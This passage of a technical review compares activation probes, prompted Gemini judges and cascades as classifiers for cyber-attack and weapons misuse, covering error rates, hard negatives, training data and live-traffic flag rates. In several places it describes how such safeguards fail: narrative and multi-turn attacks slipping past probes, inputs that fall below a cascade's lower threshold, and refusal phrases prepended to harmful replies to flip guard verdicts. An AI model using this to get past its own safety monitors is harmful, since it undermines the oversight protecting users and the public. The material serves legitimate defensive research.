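To rank probes and judges together, Kramár and colleagues took a weighted average of each one's error rates on nine test sets. They used the same weights as when choosing thresholds: 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false positives on hard negatives. One more percentage point of false positives on an ordinary test set therefore raises this average as much as ten more points of misses on an attack set. The last column uses their original weight of 1 for missed attacks.

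| Classifier | Weighted error, misses weighted 5 (%) | Weighted error, misses weighted 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 2.04 | 1.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 2.21 | 0.94 |
| Rolling attention probe, highest single tokens | 2.50 | 0.95 |
| AlphaEvolve's final design | 2.53 | 0.96 |
| Rolling attention probe (selected) | 2.64 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 3.71 | 1.78 |
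| Linear probe, mean | 6.18 | 1.63 |

Kramár and colleagues write that the rolling attention probe with the highest-single-token rule outperforms all the language models, but in their main results it does worse than both Flash and Pro. Their introduction more accurately describes the best probes as comparable to those two models. With the earlier weights, the selected probe does outperform every Gemini model, so the stronger claim may be left over from that version.

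The ranking changes partly because the researchers reset the probes' thresholds for each set of weights. The Gemini judges have no threshold, so their error rates stay the same. Flash flags relatively many security questions and misses few attacks, which helps it only when misses are weighted heavily.

The differences between the top classifiers are also small compared with the uncertainty. The team trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. Another 100 could have produced a noticeably different best version. The error bars for probes include this variation but not the uncertainty from the limited size of the test set, while those for the judges include only the test-set uncertainty. By the paper's formula, Flash's margin of error is roughly ±0.4 points, more than twice its lead over Pro.

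The absolute values also need some caution. Applying the stated weights directly to the nine published error rates still ranks Flash first, but it gives about 3.1% for Flash and 4.2% for the selected probe, so the paper's calculation must differ from its formula.

Flash and the selected probe each missed 8.6% of short attacks, so their false-positive rates can be compared directly. Flash flagged fewer ordinary short prompts (0.3% compared with 0.7%) but about twice as many harmless security questions (14.1% compared with 6.7%). Flash would therefore be the better choice for a general chatbot, while the probe might be better for a service for security professionals.

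### Probes and fine-tuned models at Anthropic

*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares its all-layer probe with two text classifiers trained for the same task, one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and another about a third of Haiku's size. Cunningham and colleagues used the same roughly 7,000 red-team exchanges as in their tests of smoothing, and again set each threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat.

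The probe let fewer attacks succeed than the smaller classifier did and came close to the Haiku classifier. It was trained on only about a quarter of the available exchanges, and more examples did not help. Although false positive rates were matched on WildChat, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did, by an amount the paper does not report. It would therefore be less competitive than the attack results suggest for a developer with many scientists among its users. The test also used a fixed set of attacks, so the red-teamers could not adapt to the probe.

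*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers*, an earlier Anthropic study published in 2025, found a larger gap. Cunningham and colleagues trained classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. The harmful test prompts included disguises that were not in the training data and attacks by red-teamers. The researchers scored each classifier by its average recall at low false positive rates, the measure He and colleagues later used.

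They describe their linear probes as comparable to a text classifier 2% of the size of the main model. The moving-average probe did somewhat better than that classifier and worse than one that uses 9% of the main model's compute. The mean-pooled probe did worse than the smallest classifier, which uses 0.6%. The 2026 probe may have come closer to a strong text classifier because it used every layer and a better training loss, but the two studies also used different models and data.

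The 2025 study also tested a method between a probe and a separate model. It retrains a copy of the main model's last layer to classify prompts and reuses the computation from all earlier layers. This method performed slightly better than a separate classifier that uses 25% as much compute as the main model, and nearly as well as a fully retrained copy of the main model. The reported added compute is about 4%, but this figure is illustrative because the true one is confidential.

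Partly retrained models had a higher loss on familiar validation data than fully retrained classifiers that did equally well on the test prompts. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the larger model's representations help on unfamiliar inputs. A developer choosing between the two by validation loss would have missed this advantage.

### Averaging a probe with a text classifier

Two classifiers can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes. On the red-team exchanges, Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's ranking agreed less with the Haiku classifier's than the two text classifiers' rankings agreed with each other. They then combined pairs of classifiers by taking a weighted average of the scores before the sigmoid:

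$$z = \alpha z_1 + (1-\alpha) z_2$$

Averaging the probe's scores with the Haiku classifier's stopped substantially more attacks than using either alone. Averaging the two text classifiers' scores helped only a little, even though that combination cost more to run.

A simple model shows why correlation matters. Suppose two classifiers each score harmful inputs 4 standard deviations higher than harmless ones on average, and their scores follow bell curves. If the random parts of their scores have a correlation of $\rho$, averaging raises the separation to

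$$4\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho}}$$

| Classifier | Separation | Harmful inputs missed at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Either one alone | 4.00 | 18% |
| Average, correlation 0.9 | 4.10 | 16% |
| Average, correlation 0.5 | 4.62 | 6% |

Cunningham and colleagues chose the weight $\alpha$ for each pair on the test set, which makes the averages look somewhat better than they would on new data. But equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier, so choosing $\alpha$ this way probably accounts for little of the gain.

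### Cascades

Averaging on every input requires running the text classifier on every input. A cascade saves most of that cost by using the probe to screen everything and passing on only some cases. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, on the probe's score $s$:

$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{harmless} & \text{if } s \le \tau_1 \\ \text{the judge's answer} & \text{if } \tau_1 < s < \tau_2 \\ \text{harmful} & \text{if } s \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

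One paper reports that a cascade of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost. The paper gives two figures, 8% and about 3%, for the share of prompts the probe sent to Flash at the setting with the lowest error.

Adding a less accurate classifier can improve on the judge alone because the probe can clear harmless prompts that the judge would wrongly flag. Suppose there are 10,000 harmless prompts and 100 harmful ones, and the judge alone wrongly flags 30 and misses 9. The probe clears the 9,500 harmless prompts with the lowest scores, including 24 of the 30 that the judge would have flagged. It also clears one harmful prompt that the judge would have caught. The false positive rate falls from 0.30% to 0.06%, while the miss rate rises from 9% to 10%. If false positives have ten times the weight of misses, the weighted error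 falls from 1.09% to 0.96%, and only about 6% of the prompts go to the judge. An upper threshold can also help by flagging harmful prompts that the judge would miss.

To find the best thresholds, the researchers start by sending everything to the judge and then return prompts to the probe from both ends of its score range. Returning the $k$ lowest-scoring prompts changes the total error by

$$L(k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(\ell_i^{\text{harmless}} - \ell_i^{\text{judge}}\right)$$

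Here $\ell_i^{\text{harmless}}$ is the weighted error from labeling prompt $i$ harmless, and $\ell_i^{\text{judge}}$ is the error from letting the judge decide. A negative sum means the cascade reduces both error and judge calls. A matching sum covers the highest-scoring prompts. The method first returns the prompts that add the least error for each judge call saved.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. Most of the error bars overlap, and the team chose the best point using the test results, which may have made it look better than it would on new data.

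Anthropic's cascades use a single threshold, so the probe can clear an exchange or pass it on but cannot flag it alone. The average cost is

$$C = C_{\text{probe}} + f\,C_{\text{classifier}}$$

where $f$ is the share passed on. In the 2025 study, a cascade with a moving-average probe cut the cost of a classifier as large as the main model by more than ten times, with little loss of accuracy. The 2026 version averages the two scores for every exchange it passes on. On the red-team exchanges, it did better than the Haiku classifier alone at a hundredth of the cost.

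The probe reduces both terms of the formula. Anthropic's previous cascade used a small language model as its first stage, which accounted for about 77% of the system's cost because it ran on all traffic. Using a probe instead removes nearly all of that cost. The probe also passed only about 5.5% of live traffic to the second stage, down from 10%. The new cost should therefore be about 0.23 × 0.55, or 13%, of the old one, which matches the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

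This saving did not make the system noticeably easier to break. Red-teamers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the previous cascade. At that earlier rate, they would have found about 1.7 in 198,000, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

A cascade is vulnerable to inputs that the probe confidently gets wrong. An attack that scores below the lower threshold never reaches the second classifier, even if that classifier would easily have caught it. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds on data that contained no narratives, and they do not report the cascade's error on each test set, so it is unclear how many of the narratives that Flash recognised would have reached it.

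### Which classifier loses least under each shift

The table shows how much each classifier's miss rate changes, in percentage points, when attacks take a new form instead of being plain and short. The changes are calculated from the results of Kramár and colleagues.

| Form of attack | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long prompts | −5.6 | −2.5 | −2.6 |
| Known jailbreak transformations | −6.2 | +0.2 | −5.4 |
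| Multi-turn conversations | +17.7 | +4.9 | +4.8 |
| Narratives | +33.9 | +12.1 | +17.9 |

The two larger Gemini models lose much less performance than the probe on conversations and narratives. With suitable pooling, the probe holds up at least as well as they do on long prompts and known transformations. Some of these test sets contain different underlying requests, so the form of the attack may not explain the whole change in performance. Not all prompted judges are this stable, since Flash Lite missed most long attacks and the Llama judge missed most injections.

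In Fomin's test, LlamaGuard did best by a wide margin on plain harmful requests from new sources, while the probe did best on injections at false positive rates of 3% or more. The probe also did better on messages hidden in verse in Youstra and colleagues' study. In each case, the classifier that did better had trained on a similar kind of attack. None of these studies compares all three kinds of classifier across languages.

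A large judge helps most on stories and long conversations, so developers who expect either have the most reason to pay for one. They should set the cascade's lower threshold using examples of both. Otherwise, the probe may clear these inputs without sending them to the judge.

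## Changing the training data: benign look-alikes and wider mixtures

Retraining a probe takes little compute, because the language model stays the same and only the probe's few weights change. The benefit depends on which examples the developer trains on. Researchers have measured how many kinds of example a probe needs, but have done little to measure how much hard negatives (benign examples that look harmful) help.

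### What hard negatives do to a probe's weights

Suppose a probe's only inputs are whether a request contains the word "exploit" and whether it asks for help breaking into someone else's system. The table shows four invented requests and their scores from two versions of this probe, each a support vector machine that flags anything above 0. The first version trains on only the top and bottom rows, and the second trains on all four.

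| Request | "exploit" | Break-in | Label | Score, two examples | Score, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write an exploit for my neighbour's router | 1 | 1 | harmful | +1 | +1 |
| Does this update fix the router exploit? | 1 | 0 | harmless | 0 | −1 |
| Get me into my neighbour's email | 0 | 1 | harmful | 0 | +1 |
| How do I back up my email? | 0 | 0 | harmless | −1 | −1 |

The two versions use these formulas:

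$$\text{before: } 1 \times \text{exploit} + 1 \times \text{break-in} - 1 \qquad \text{after: } 0 \times \text{exploit} + 2 \times \text{break-in} - 1$$

In the smaller training set, the word and the intent always occur together, so the probe gives them equal weight and the two middle requests fall exactly on the boundary. In the larger set, the word appears once in each class and no longer predicts the label, so its weight drops to 0. A real probe has no separate input for a word, but training can reduce the probe's weight along the directions in activation space that represent the word.

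Harmful examples without the word matter too, because the word's weight depends on how often it appears in both harmful and harmless examples. If 20% of harmful examples and 1% of harmless ones contain "exploit", a classifier that scores each word separately gives it a weight of log(20/1), or 3.0. If the developer adds defensive questions until 20% of harmless examples contain the word, the weight falls to 0. At 40%, the weight is −0.7, and an attacker can lower the score by mentioning exploits.

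Another way to break the link is to delete the examples that create it. McKenzie and colleagues did this after finding that GPT-4o relied too much on particular words when asked directly for high- and low-stakes messages. They used a word-count classifier to find and remove messages in which words such as "minor" or "trivial" dominated the decision. Deletion is easier than writing counterexamples, but it gives the probe no training examples in which the word is misleading.

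### Google DeepMind's training mix

Kramár and colleagues combined five kinds of data to train their cyber-attack probes.

| Training data | Source | Examples listed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless requests | random traffic from one Google product, and data used to train Gemini | 1,206 |
| Harmless security questions | chosen and labelled by cybersecurity experts | not listed |
| Harmless security conversations | synthetic, made by joining single-turn conversations | not listed |
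| Short attacks | chosen and labelled by cybersecurity experts | 1,928 |
| Attack conversations | synthetic | 41 |

The expert-labelled questions include requests to explain past breaches or check code for vulnerabilities during development, and questions from learners on security training sites. The paper states that the probes were trained on both kinds of hard negative, but the listed sizes add up to the stated total of 3,175 without them, so it is unclear how many hard negatives the researchers used.

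The selected probe flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions, compared with 14.1% for prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, but this difference does not show that hard negatives helped. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was not trained as a classifier on these examples, also flagged 6.7%, although it missed almost twice as many short attacks as the probe. Probes trained only on short prompts and conversations flagged between 4.7% and 17.5%, so pooling and the choice of threshold alone make a large difference. Measuring the effect of hard negatives would require training the same probe with and without them and comparing false positives at equal recall. None of the harm-probe studies discussed here included this comparison.

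The threshold also limits what the training data can achieve. According to the paper's dataset overview, the data used to choose thresholds contained no hard negatives, so the weight of 2 on wrongly flagging them could affect the final comparison of classifiers but not the thresholds. When the team gave missed attacks less weight, the selected probe flagged only 2.0% of the harmless security questions, but its miss rate on short attacks rose from 8.6% to 16.7%. A developer who wants to avoid flagging security professionals should include hard negatives when setting the threshold as well as in training.

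### Combinations that training sets lack

Results for guard models don't isolate the effect of hard negatives either. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) describes a model trained on WildGuardMix, a public dataset for guard models. The model wrongly flagged 4.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts, while Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80%. But the guard model also differs from those probes in architecture and method, so the hard negatives in its training data may explain only part of the gap, or none of it.

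Large datasets can also lack harmful examples that look harmless. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examined WildGuardMix's responses to harmful prompts and found no refusals labelled harmful. A second training set had 114 refusals labelled harmful, or 0.58% of its refusals. A guard model trained on such data can learn that a refusal phrase means the response is safe. The researchers tested for this by adding refusal phrases to the start of harmful responses and counting how often guard models' verdicts changed to harmless. The most effective phrase varied between models, which suggests that the models react to refusals in general, not to one fixed string.

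Some missing combinations are hard to collect. Zhao and colleagues' Latent Guard needs harmful requests that the model answers to distinguish harmfulness from refusal, so their recipe adds such requests to the harmful examples. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) repeated the recipe on 15 models and found that the models answered almost none of the harmful requests in the source datasets. For 14 of the models, refused requests still made up at least 95% of the enlarged harmful set. Adding data from the same sources therefore could not separate harmfulness from refusal, and a developer would need harmful requests that get past the model's refusals.

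### Remedies that reuse the same examples

Since new examples are expensive, researchers have developed methods meant to stop a classifier from relying on where its training data came from. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin tested seven of these methods, the first six on Llama-3.1-8B and the last on Gemma-3-27B. The changes are percentage-point differences in average accuracy on left-out datasets.

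| Remedy | Change |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training against dataset identity | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weighting each example by 1 / dataset size | −1.0 |
| Weighting each example by 1 / square root of dataset size | −0.5 |
| Giving attack categories equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balancing harmful and harmless examples | 0.0 within datasets, −0.1 overall |
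| Deleting shortcut features from the autoencoder | +0.7 |

None of these is nearly as large as the fall in accuracy they were meant to reverse. Fomin's 8.4-point gap for Llama is in AUC, so it isn't directly comparable with the table. But on each of the six datasets with official test splits, accuracy was 1 to 25 points lower when he left that dataset out of training entirely.

Reweighting fails because it doesn't add the missing examples. If a developer has only the top and bottom rows of the four security requests, the word and the intent occur together however much weight each row gets. Weighting prompts inversely to dataset size makes an AdvBench prompt count about 29 times as much as one from BIPIA, because BIPIA has 15,000 prompts and AdvBench has 520, but it adds no harmless prompts that read like AdvBench. Balancing the classes had almost no effect, partly because the original probe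 already balanced them.

In adversarial training, one network learns to detect attacks while a second learns to identify the source dataset from the first network's internal representation. The first is also trained to hide the source from the second. But 11 of the 17 datasets contain only one class, so any representation that reveals their labels also reveals something about the source. Detecting attacks therefore conflicts with hiding the source. Accuracy rose by 13 points on BIPIA and fell by 9 on Mosscap. Fomin found no settings that both improved the average and gave stable results across random starting points, but he did not search exhaustively.

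### How many kinds of example a probe needs

A wider mixture adds new kinds of example instead of more of the same kind. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) measured when this helps. Each probe detected either high-stakes situations, replies that could plausibly lead to someone's injury, or replies that follow the user's instruction. Four language models wrote the training conversations. Three of the four test sets for harmful replies pair each prompt with a harmful and a harmless reply, so a probe that recognised only the topic would do no better than guessing on those sets.

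For each test set, Checkervarty fitted a curve to the AUC after training on $n$ examples:

$$A(n) = L + \frac{U-L}{1+(n/m)^{-k}}$$

The curve rises from $L$ towards $U$, and $k$ sets its steepness. At $n = m$, the probe makes half of the possible gain. The median $m$ was 22 examples for both harmful replies and high-stakes situations, and 164 for following instructions. With $k = 1$, training on 80 examples gives 78% of the possible gain if $m$ is 22, but only 33% if $m$ is 164.

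The main reason for this difference is how well training on one kind of example transfers to the others. Checkervarty trained probes with and without examples of the kind in each test set. The table shows how much of the full mixture's gain remained without those examples, and the AUC of probes trained on one kind and tested on the rest. "Real" examples come from the same sources as the test sets.

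| Task | Gain from other kinds, synthetic | Gain from other kinds, real | AUC on other kinds, synthetic | AUC on other kinds, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 95% | 95% | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful replies | 90% | 76% | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Following instructions | about 67% | 51% | 0.80 | 0.59 |

For harmful replies, other kinds of data provide most of the gain, but less of it with real examples than with synthetic ones. Once the developer knows what is missing, about seven synthetic examples of the right kind were typically enough for half of the possible gain. A developer can also run the test in the last columns before seeing any traffic, using only generated data. If a probe trained on one kind does badly on another, the training set needs both.

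These numbers probably overstate how well a harm probe would work on live traffic. The study's definition of harm covers physical injury, not fraud or malware, and its only measure of accuracy is AUC. Checkervarty also used a sample from the same sources as the test sets to decide when to stop training. On two of the smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-1B, the probes for harmful replies were still improving at 590 examples.

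Anthropic's results are consistent with variety in the training data mattering more than volume. Cunningham and colleagues got no benefit from training on more than about a quarter of their exchanges. Yes-or-no labels from the synthetic data pipeline worked about as well as the more precise graded scores from a fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 classifier. For future work, the researchers suggest data that better represent production traffic and synthetic examples aimed at the intended boundary.

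More varied training data can also make a probe worse. When Fomin left LLMail's injections out of training, the probe caught 71% of them. When he also removed the two other datasets of hidden instructions, it caught 81%. He attributes the improvement to removing a confounding signal. A developer who adds a dataset should therefore check recall on each of the others, because average recall can hide a drop on one of them.

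### Training on text from other models

Probes that read answers also face a mismatch in who wrote the text. Their training answers often come from a different model, but in use they read the monitored model's activations as it writes its own answer. The monitored model may assign the training answers a low probability, and its activations may reflect this as well as the content. Probes that read only the user's request avoid this problem because the monitored model doesn't write the request in training or in use.

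There is little evidence on how much this matters for harm. Checkervarty cites work by Kirch and colleagues which found that the effect of the generation method varies greatly by behaviour, and is largest for behaviours defined by a response's intent rather than its surface form. In Checkervarty's own experiments, the generator, the probed model and the detail of the prompt together explained less than 10% of the variation in how many examples a probe needed. None of the four generators was a model whose activations the probes read, so the study leaves open whether the monitored model's own answers would work better.

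### Adding a few examples from the target

McKenzie and colleagues tested the most direct way to close the gap: training on data from the setting where the probe will be used. They took a probe trained on synthetic messages and trained it further on examples from the development splits of four test datasets. As few as 32 examples improved the mean AUC, and with more examples the probe outperformed a prompted Llama-3.3-70B.

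A probe trained on both synthetic data and target examples did better than one trained only on the target examples. The difference was largest when there were few target examples, but it remained with 256. The simpler method, mean pooling, did best with small training sets, while attention pooling needed more examples to reach its highest AUC.

A developer would find it much harder to get 32 examples like these from live traffic. Half of them were high-stakes, and GPT-4o had labelled them the same way as the test data. If one request in a thousand is harmful, finding 16 harmful requests by random sampling means labelling about 16,000. The target examples also came from the same datasets as the test examples, so the probe may have learned features of those datasets as well as the concept of high stakes.

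### Writing the rule for dual-use requests

Hard negatives can also raise the miss rate. Suppose ordinary requests score 0 on average, hard negatives 2 and attacks 4, and each group is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A probe trained without hard negatives might put its boundary at 2, halfway between ordinary requests and attacks. Training with them moves the boundary up, so more attacks fall below it. It may also change the probe's direction.

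| Boundary | Hard negatives flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| 2, between ordinary requests and attacks | 50% | 2% |
| 3, between hard negatives and attacks | 16% | 16% |
| Halfway, if a new direction widens their separation from 2 to 3 | 7% | 7% |

In the second row, the developer has only traded false positives for missed attacks, and could have done that by raising the threshold. In the third row, the new examples have improved the probe, though it still misses more attacks than before.

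The result also depends on what counts as a hard negative. The text of a dual-use (or dual-intent) request often does not show whether its purpose is good or bad. Two reasonable rules give different labels to these invented requests:

| Request | Harmful if it involves unauthorised access | Harmful if the answer would contain working attack code |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how a past breach happened | no | no |
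| Check my own code for security holes | no | no |
| Write a working exploit for a published flaw | no | yes |
| Guess the password to my neighbour's email | yes | no |

The request for a working exploit is a hard negative under the first rule, so training on it moves the boundary towards attacks, but the second rule counts it as an attack. Labellers without a written rule will probably label such requests both ways. If they mark 40% of nearly identical requests as harmful, the probe learns to score them 0.4, because that score minimises the cross-entropy loss. Adding more examples labelled this way brings the scores closer to 0.4, and small changes in wording can then push a request across the threshold.

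Dropping doubtful examples, as Mazeika and colleagues and McKenzie and colleagues did, avoids contradictory labels but leaves the boundary between harmful and harmless undefined. Filters can also drop such examples unintentionally. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) trains chat models not to refuse harmless prompts from WildJailbreak that resemble jailbreaks. It keeps a prompt only if the model answers at least one of four attempts. An 8-billion-parameter model refused 17.5% of attempts. If every prompt were equally likely to be refused, only about 0.1% would be refused all four times, but the filter removed 9%. Many of the removed prompts are therefore either harmless ones that the model consistently mistakes for attacks, which a probe developer would want to keep, or mislabeled ones, which the developer would want to correct.

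Cunningham and colleagues generate their synthetic training data from a "constitution", a written set of principles about weapons-related content. A developer who starts with written principles can write examples for each side of every clause, and can use the clause to decide how to label a request for a working exploit.

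## Measuring and retraining on live traffic

Examples generated from written principles cover only the situations someone thought of. Live traffic contains what users actually send, but it has no labels and almost all of it is harmless. This makes it useful for finding false positives but poorly suited to finding missed attacks.

### A month in shadow deployment

In a shadow deployment, a classifier scores live traffic and the developer records the results without acting on them. Cunningham and colleagues ran Anthropic's finished cascade this way on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The second stage cleared about 99% of the exchanges it received, so refusing everything above the probe's threshold would have blocked roughly 100 times as many exchanges as the full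 system flagged.

Users do not react to a classifier in shadow deployment. Once the classifier starts refusing requests, some people will rephrase and retry, which adds flags, and attackers will start to learn what gets through. The month also included the winter holidays, when fewer students and laboratory staff may have been working.

Three earlier Anthropic systems provide a comparison. Their figures come from the first week after each system went live.

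| System | Threshold set on WildChat | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 0.1% refused | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 0.1% refused | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 0.1% for the second stage alone | 0.036% |
| Cascade that starts with a probe | not stated | 0.050% |

A developer who relied on WildChat would have overestimated refusals for the first three systems by a factor of 1.4 to 2.8. Part of the gap for the third system comes from its first stage, which clears exchanges and so can only lower the refusal rate. The first two systems had the same target on WildChat, but one refused almost twice as much production traffic as the other. Two classifiers set to the same refusal rate on a public log may therefore have different rates in production. This adds some uncertainty to Anthropic's comparisons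 of probes and text classifiers, which all used the 0.1% target. The production figures come from different periods, so changes in traffic may explain some of the difference.

The cascade with a probe refused 0.05% of queries, slightly more than the two systems before it but far less than the 0.38% of production traffic that Anthropic reported for its original system in 2025. In the paper, the 0.05% is a share of all queries, harmful or not, although Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes it as a refusal rate on harmless queries.

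### What a flag rate leaves out

If $\pi$ is the base rate and $r$ is the recall, the share of traffic that a system flags is

$$F = r\pi + \text{FPR}\,(1-\pi)$$

where FPR is the false positive rate. The false positive rate can therefore be no higher than $F/(1-\pi)$, which is almost the same as $F$ when harmful exchanges are rare. This makes a flag rate of 0.05% good evidence of few false alarms. It is no evidence of recall, as the next table shows for a million exchanges, of which a hypothetical 100 are harmful.

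| Recall | Harmful exchanges flagged | Harmful exchanges missed | Harmless exchanges flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 400 | 20% |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 450 | 10% |
| 0% | 0 | 100 | 500 | 0% |

The flag rate is 0.05% in every row, so the developer can't tell the rows apart without knowing how many harmful exchanges the system let through, and nobody has labelled those. Red-teaming gives some idea of recall, but paid testers with a fixed list of weapons questions may not behave like real attackers.

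An average flag rate also hides differences between users. In help pages for Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026, Anthropic tells cybersecurity workers to expect high rates of "fallback", in which a less capable model answers a flagged request. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes Anthropic's estimate that a separate safeguard, against helping to develop frontier AI models, would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations send an average amount of traffic, the safeguard affects about 30% of their requests.

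But traffic is spread very unevenly across accounts. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) analyses logs from Chutes, a public service that runs language models. In three one-hour windows, the ten largest accounts sent between 77% and 87% of requests. With traffic this concentrated, one account can dominate the overall flag rate. An account with 10% of the traffic and a 1% flag rate adds 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate, which is twice Anthropic's total.

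The study tested detectors for a different task, finding groups of accounts that work together to copy a model, but real traffic was again harder than the synthetic users in earlier tests. A threshold that suited one hour of heavy traffic did not suit another.

A flag rate also covers only traffic that passes through the classifier. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms, which about 50,000 people could access, from May 2025 to April 2026. That period includes the whole month of the shadow deployment. An internal setting had switched off both blocking and logging, so the 133 million exchanges would not appear in any flag rate. Cunningham and colleagues had warned of this kind of failure. They found during development that infrastructure bugs can work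 as jailbreaks, and they recommend testing the complete system as well as the classifier.

### Other deployed systems

Google has published less about live performance. Kramár and colleagues credit a team that added probes to production versions of Gemini, but give no flag rate or error rate from that deployment. Their closest measurement is a test on 33,132 harmless coding prompts. The traffic in this set came from a different Google product than the training traffic, and the data used to set the threshold contained no harmless coding prompts. The selected probe flagged 0.7%. That is 14 times the flag rate of Anthropic's cascade, but the systems are not comparable. Google's figure is for a probe working alone, and coding requests resemble cyber-attacks much more than ordinary chat resembles a request for a weapon.

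Cunningham and colleagues report that OpenAI also uses two stages. A fast classifier checks whether content concerns biology, and one that uses more compute then assesses it. They do not describe the first stage as a probe or give its flag rate.

Anthropic has also used probes to monitor traffic without blocking it. *Section 3*, an online summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes these probes, which cover three categories of cyber misuse. The categories range from activity with virtually no benign purpose, such as developing computer worms, to common work with some potential for harm, such as finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave the model only to vetted partners for defensive work, so their traffic would be a useful source of hard negatives. However, the flag rate on their traffic would far overestimate the rate for the general public.

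When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic reported that the model's safeguards triggered on average in less than 5% of sessions. A session can contain many requests, so the rate per request may be much closer to 0.05%. For example, if each session has 20 requests and each request has an independent 0.25% chance of being flagged, 4.9% of sessions contain at least one flag. The Fable safeguards also cover more subjects and deliberately block many harmless requests. Anthropic's posts on these safeguards describe the classifiers as smaller AI systems and do not mention probes, so the posts are relevant here mainly for their information about retraining.

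### The retraining cycle

A developer can use live traffic to retrain a probe in six steps.

1. Draw a sample of recent exchanges, with a limit on how many come from any one account.
2. Remove names, addresses and other personal data.
3. Have a judge label each exchange according to the written policy.
4. Have people check some of the labels, including some that the judge marked harmless.
5. Run the exchanges through the monitored model to get their activations, and train the probe on them together with the older curated examples.
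6. Test the new probe on exchanges set aside at the start, from accounts and dates that do not appear in the training data.

For the fifth step, Kramár and colleagues recommend storing the activations on disk, which makes it faster to try new probe designs. Cunningham and colleagues recommend recomputing them during training, because that is faster than moving stored activations. The advice differs because Google's probes read one layer and Anthropic's read all of them. If each layer produces 4,096 two-byte numbers per token, storing the activations for a million prompts of WildChat's average length takes about 2.4 terabytes for one layer and over 100 terabytes for 46 layers. With either method, the developer has to keep the text, since an updated model will compute different activations from it.

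### When most "harmful" labels are wrong

Suppose one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, and the judge has 95% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%. In a million exchanges, it correctly labels 95 of the 100 harmful ones. It also labels about 1,000 harmless ones harmful, so only about 9% of its "harmful" labels are right. At the same base rate, only about 3% of the "harmful" labels from prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash would be right, given the error rates Kramár and colleagues measured on short prompts.

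How much these errors damage the probe depends on where they fall. If they are scattered at random over all traffic, a probe can still learn the right boundary, because 95% of truly harmful exchanges are labeled "harmful" and only 0.1% of each kind of harmless exchange are. The damage is much worse if the errors all fall on one kind of harmless request. For example, the traffic might include 5,000 defensive security questions, of which the judge labels 1,000 "harmful". Developers usually give the two classes equal total weight, so each "harmful" example counts about 900 times as much as a "harmless" one. The probe then minimizes its loss on these questions by scoring them above 0.99, so it mostly learns to detect security questions.

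A second judging pass can remove many of the wrong labels. It covers only the 1,095 exchanges that the first pass labelled harmful, so the developer can afford to use a much larger model or human reviewers. If this pass also has 95% recall, the result depends on how often it repeats the first judge's mistakes.

| Wrong labels that the second pass repeats | Wrong labels left | Correct "harmful" labels left | Share correct |
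|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, if errors are independent | 1 | 90 | 99% |
| 10% | 100 | 90 | 47% |
| 50% | 500 | 90 | 15% |

Judging errors are unlikely to be independent, because a harmless question that resembles an attack is hard for any judge. Rerunning the same model with the same instructions would repeat most of them. Using a different model, or prompting for the strongest innocent explanation, is more likely to catch them.

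The other remedy is to sample by probe score. In this invented example, the developer can label 10,000 of the million exchanges.

| Probe score | Exchanges | Truly harmful | Labelled | Weight of each | Harmful ones found on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 10,000 | 80 | 5,000 | 2 | 40 |
| Next 9% | 90,000 | 15 | 3,000 | 30 | 0.5 |
| Bottom 90% | 900,000 | 5 | 2,000 | 450 | 0.01 |

A random sample of the same size would contain one harmful exchange on average, while this sample contains about 40. The labels are also more reliable. In the top 1% of scores, the base rate is 0.8%, so 88% of the judge's "harmful" labels would be right if its false positive rate stayed at 0.1%. The rate would probably be higher, since the harmless exchanges with high scores are often the confusing ones. At a false positive rate of 2%, 28% of the "harmful" labels would be right.

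The sample no longer resembles the traffic, so the developer has to weight each exchange by one over its chance of selection, $p_i$. With labels $y_i$ of 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, the estimated number of harmful exchanges is

$$\hat{N} = \sum_i \frac{y_i}{p_i}$$

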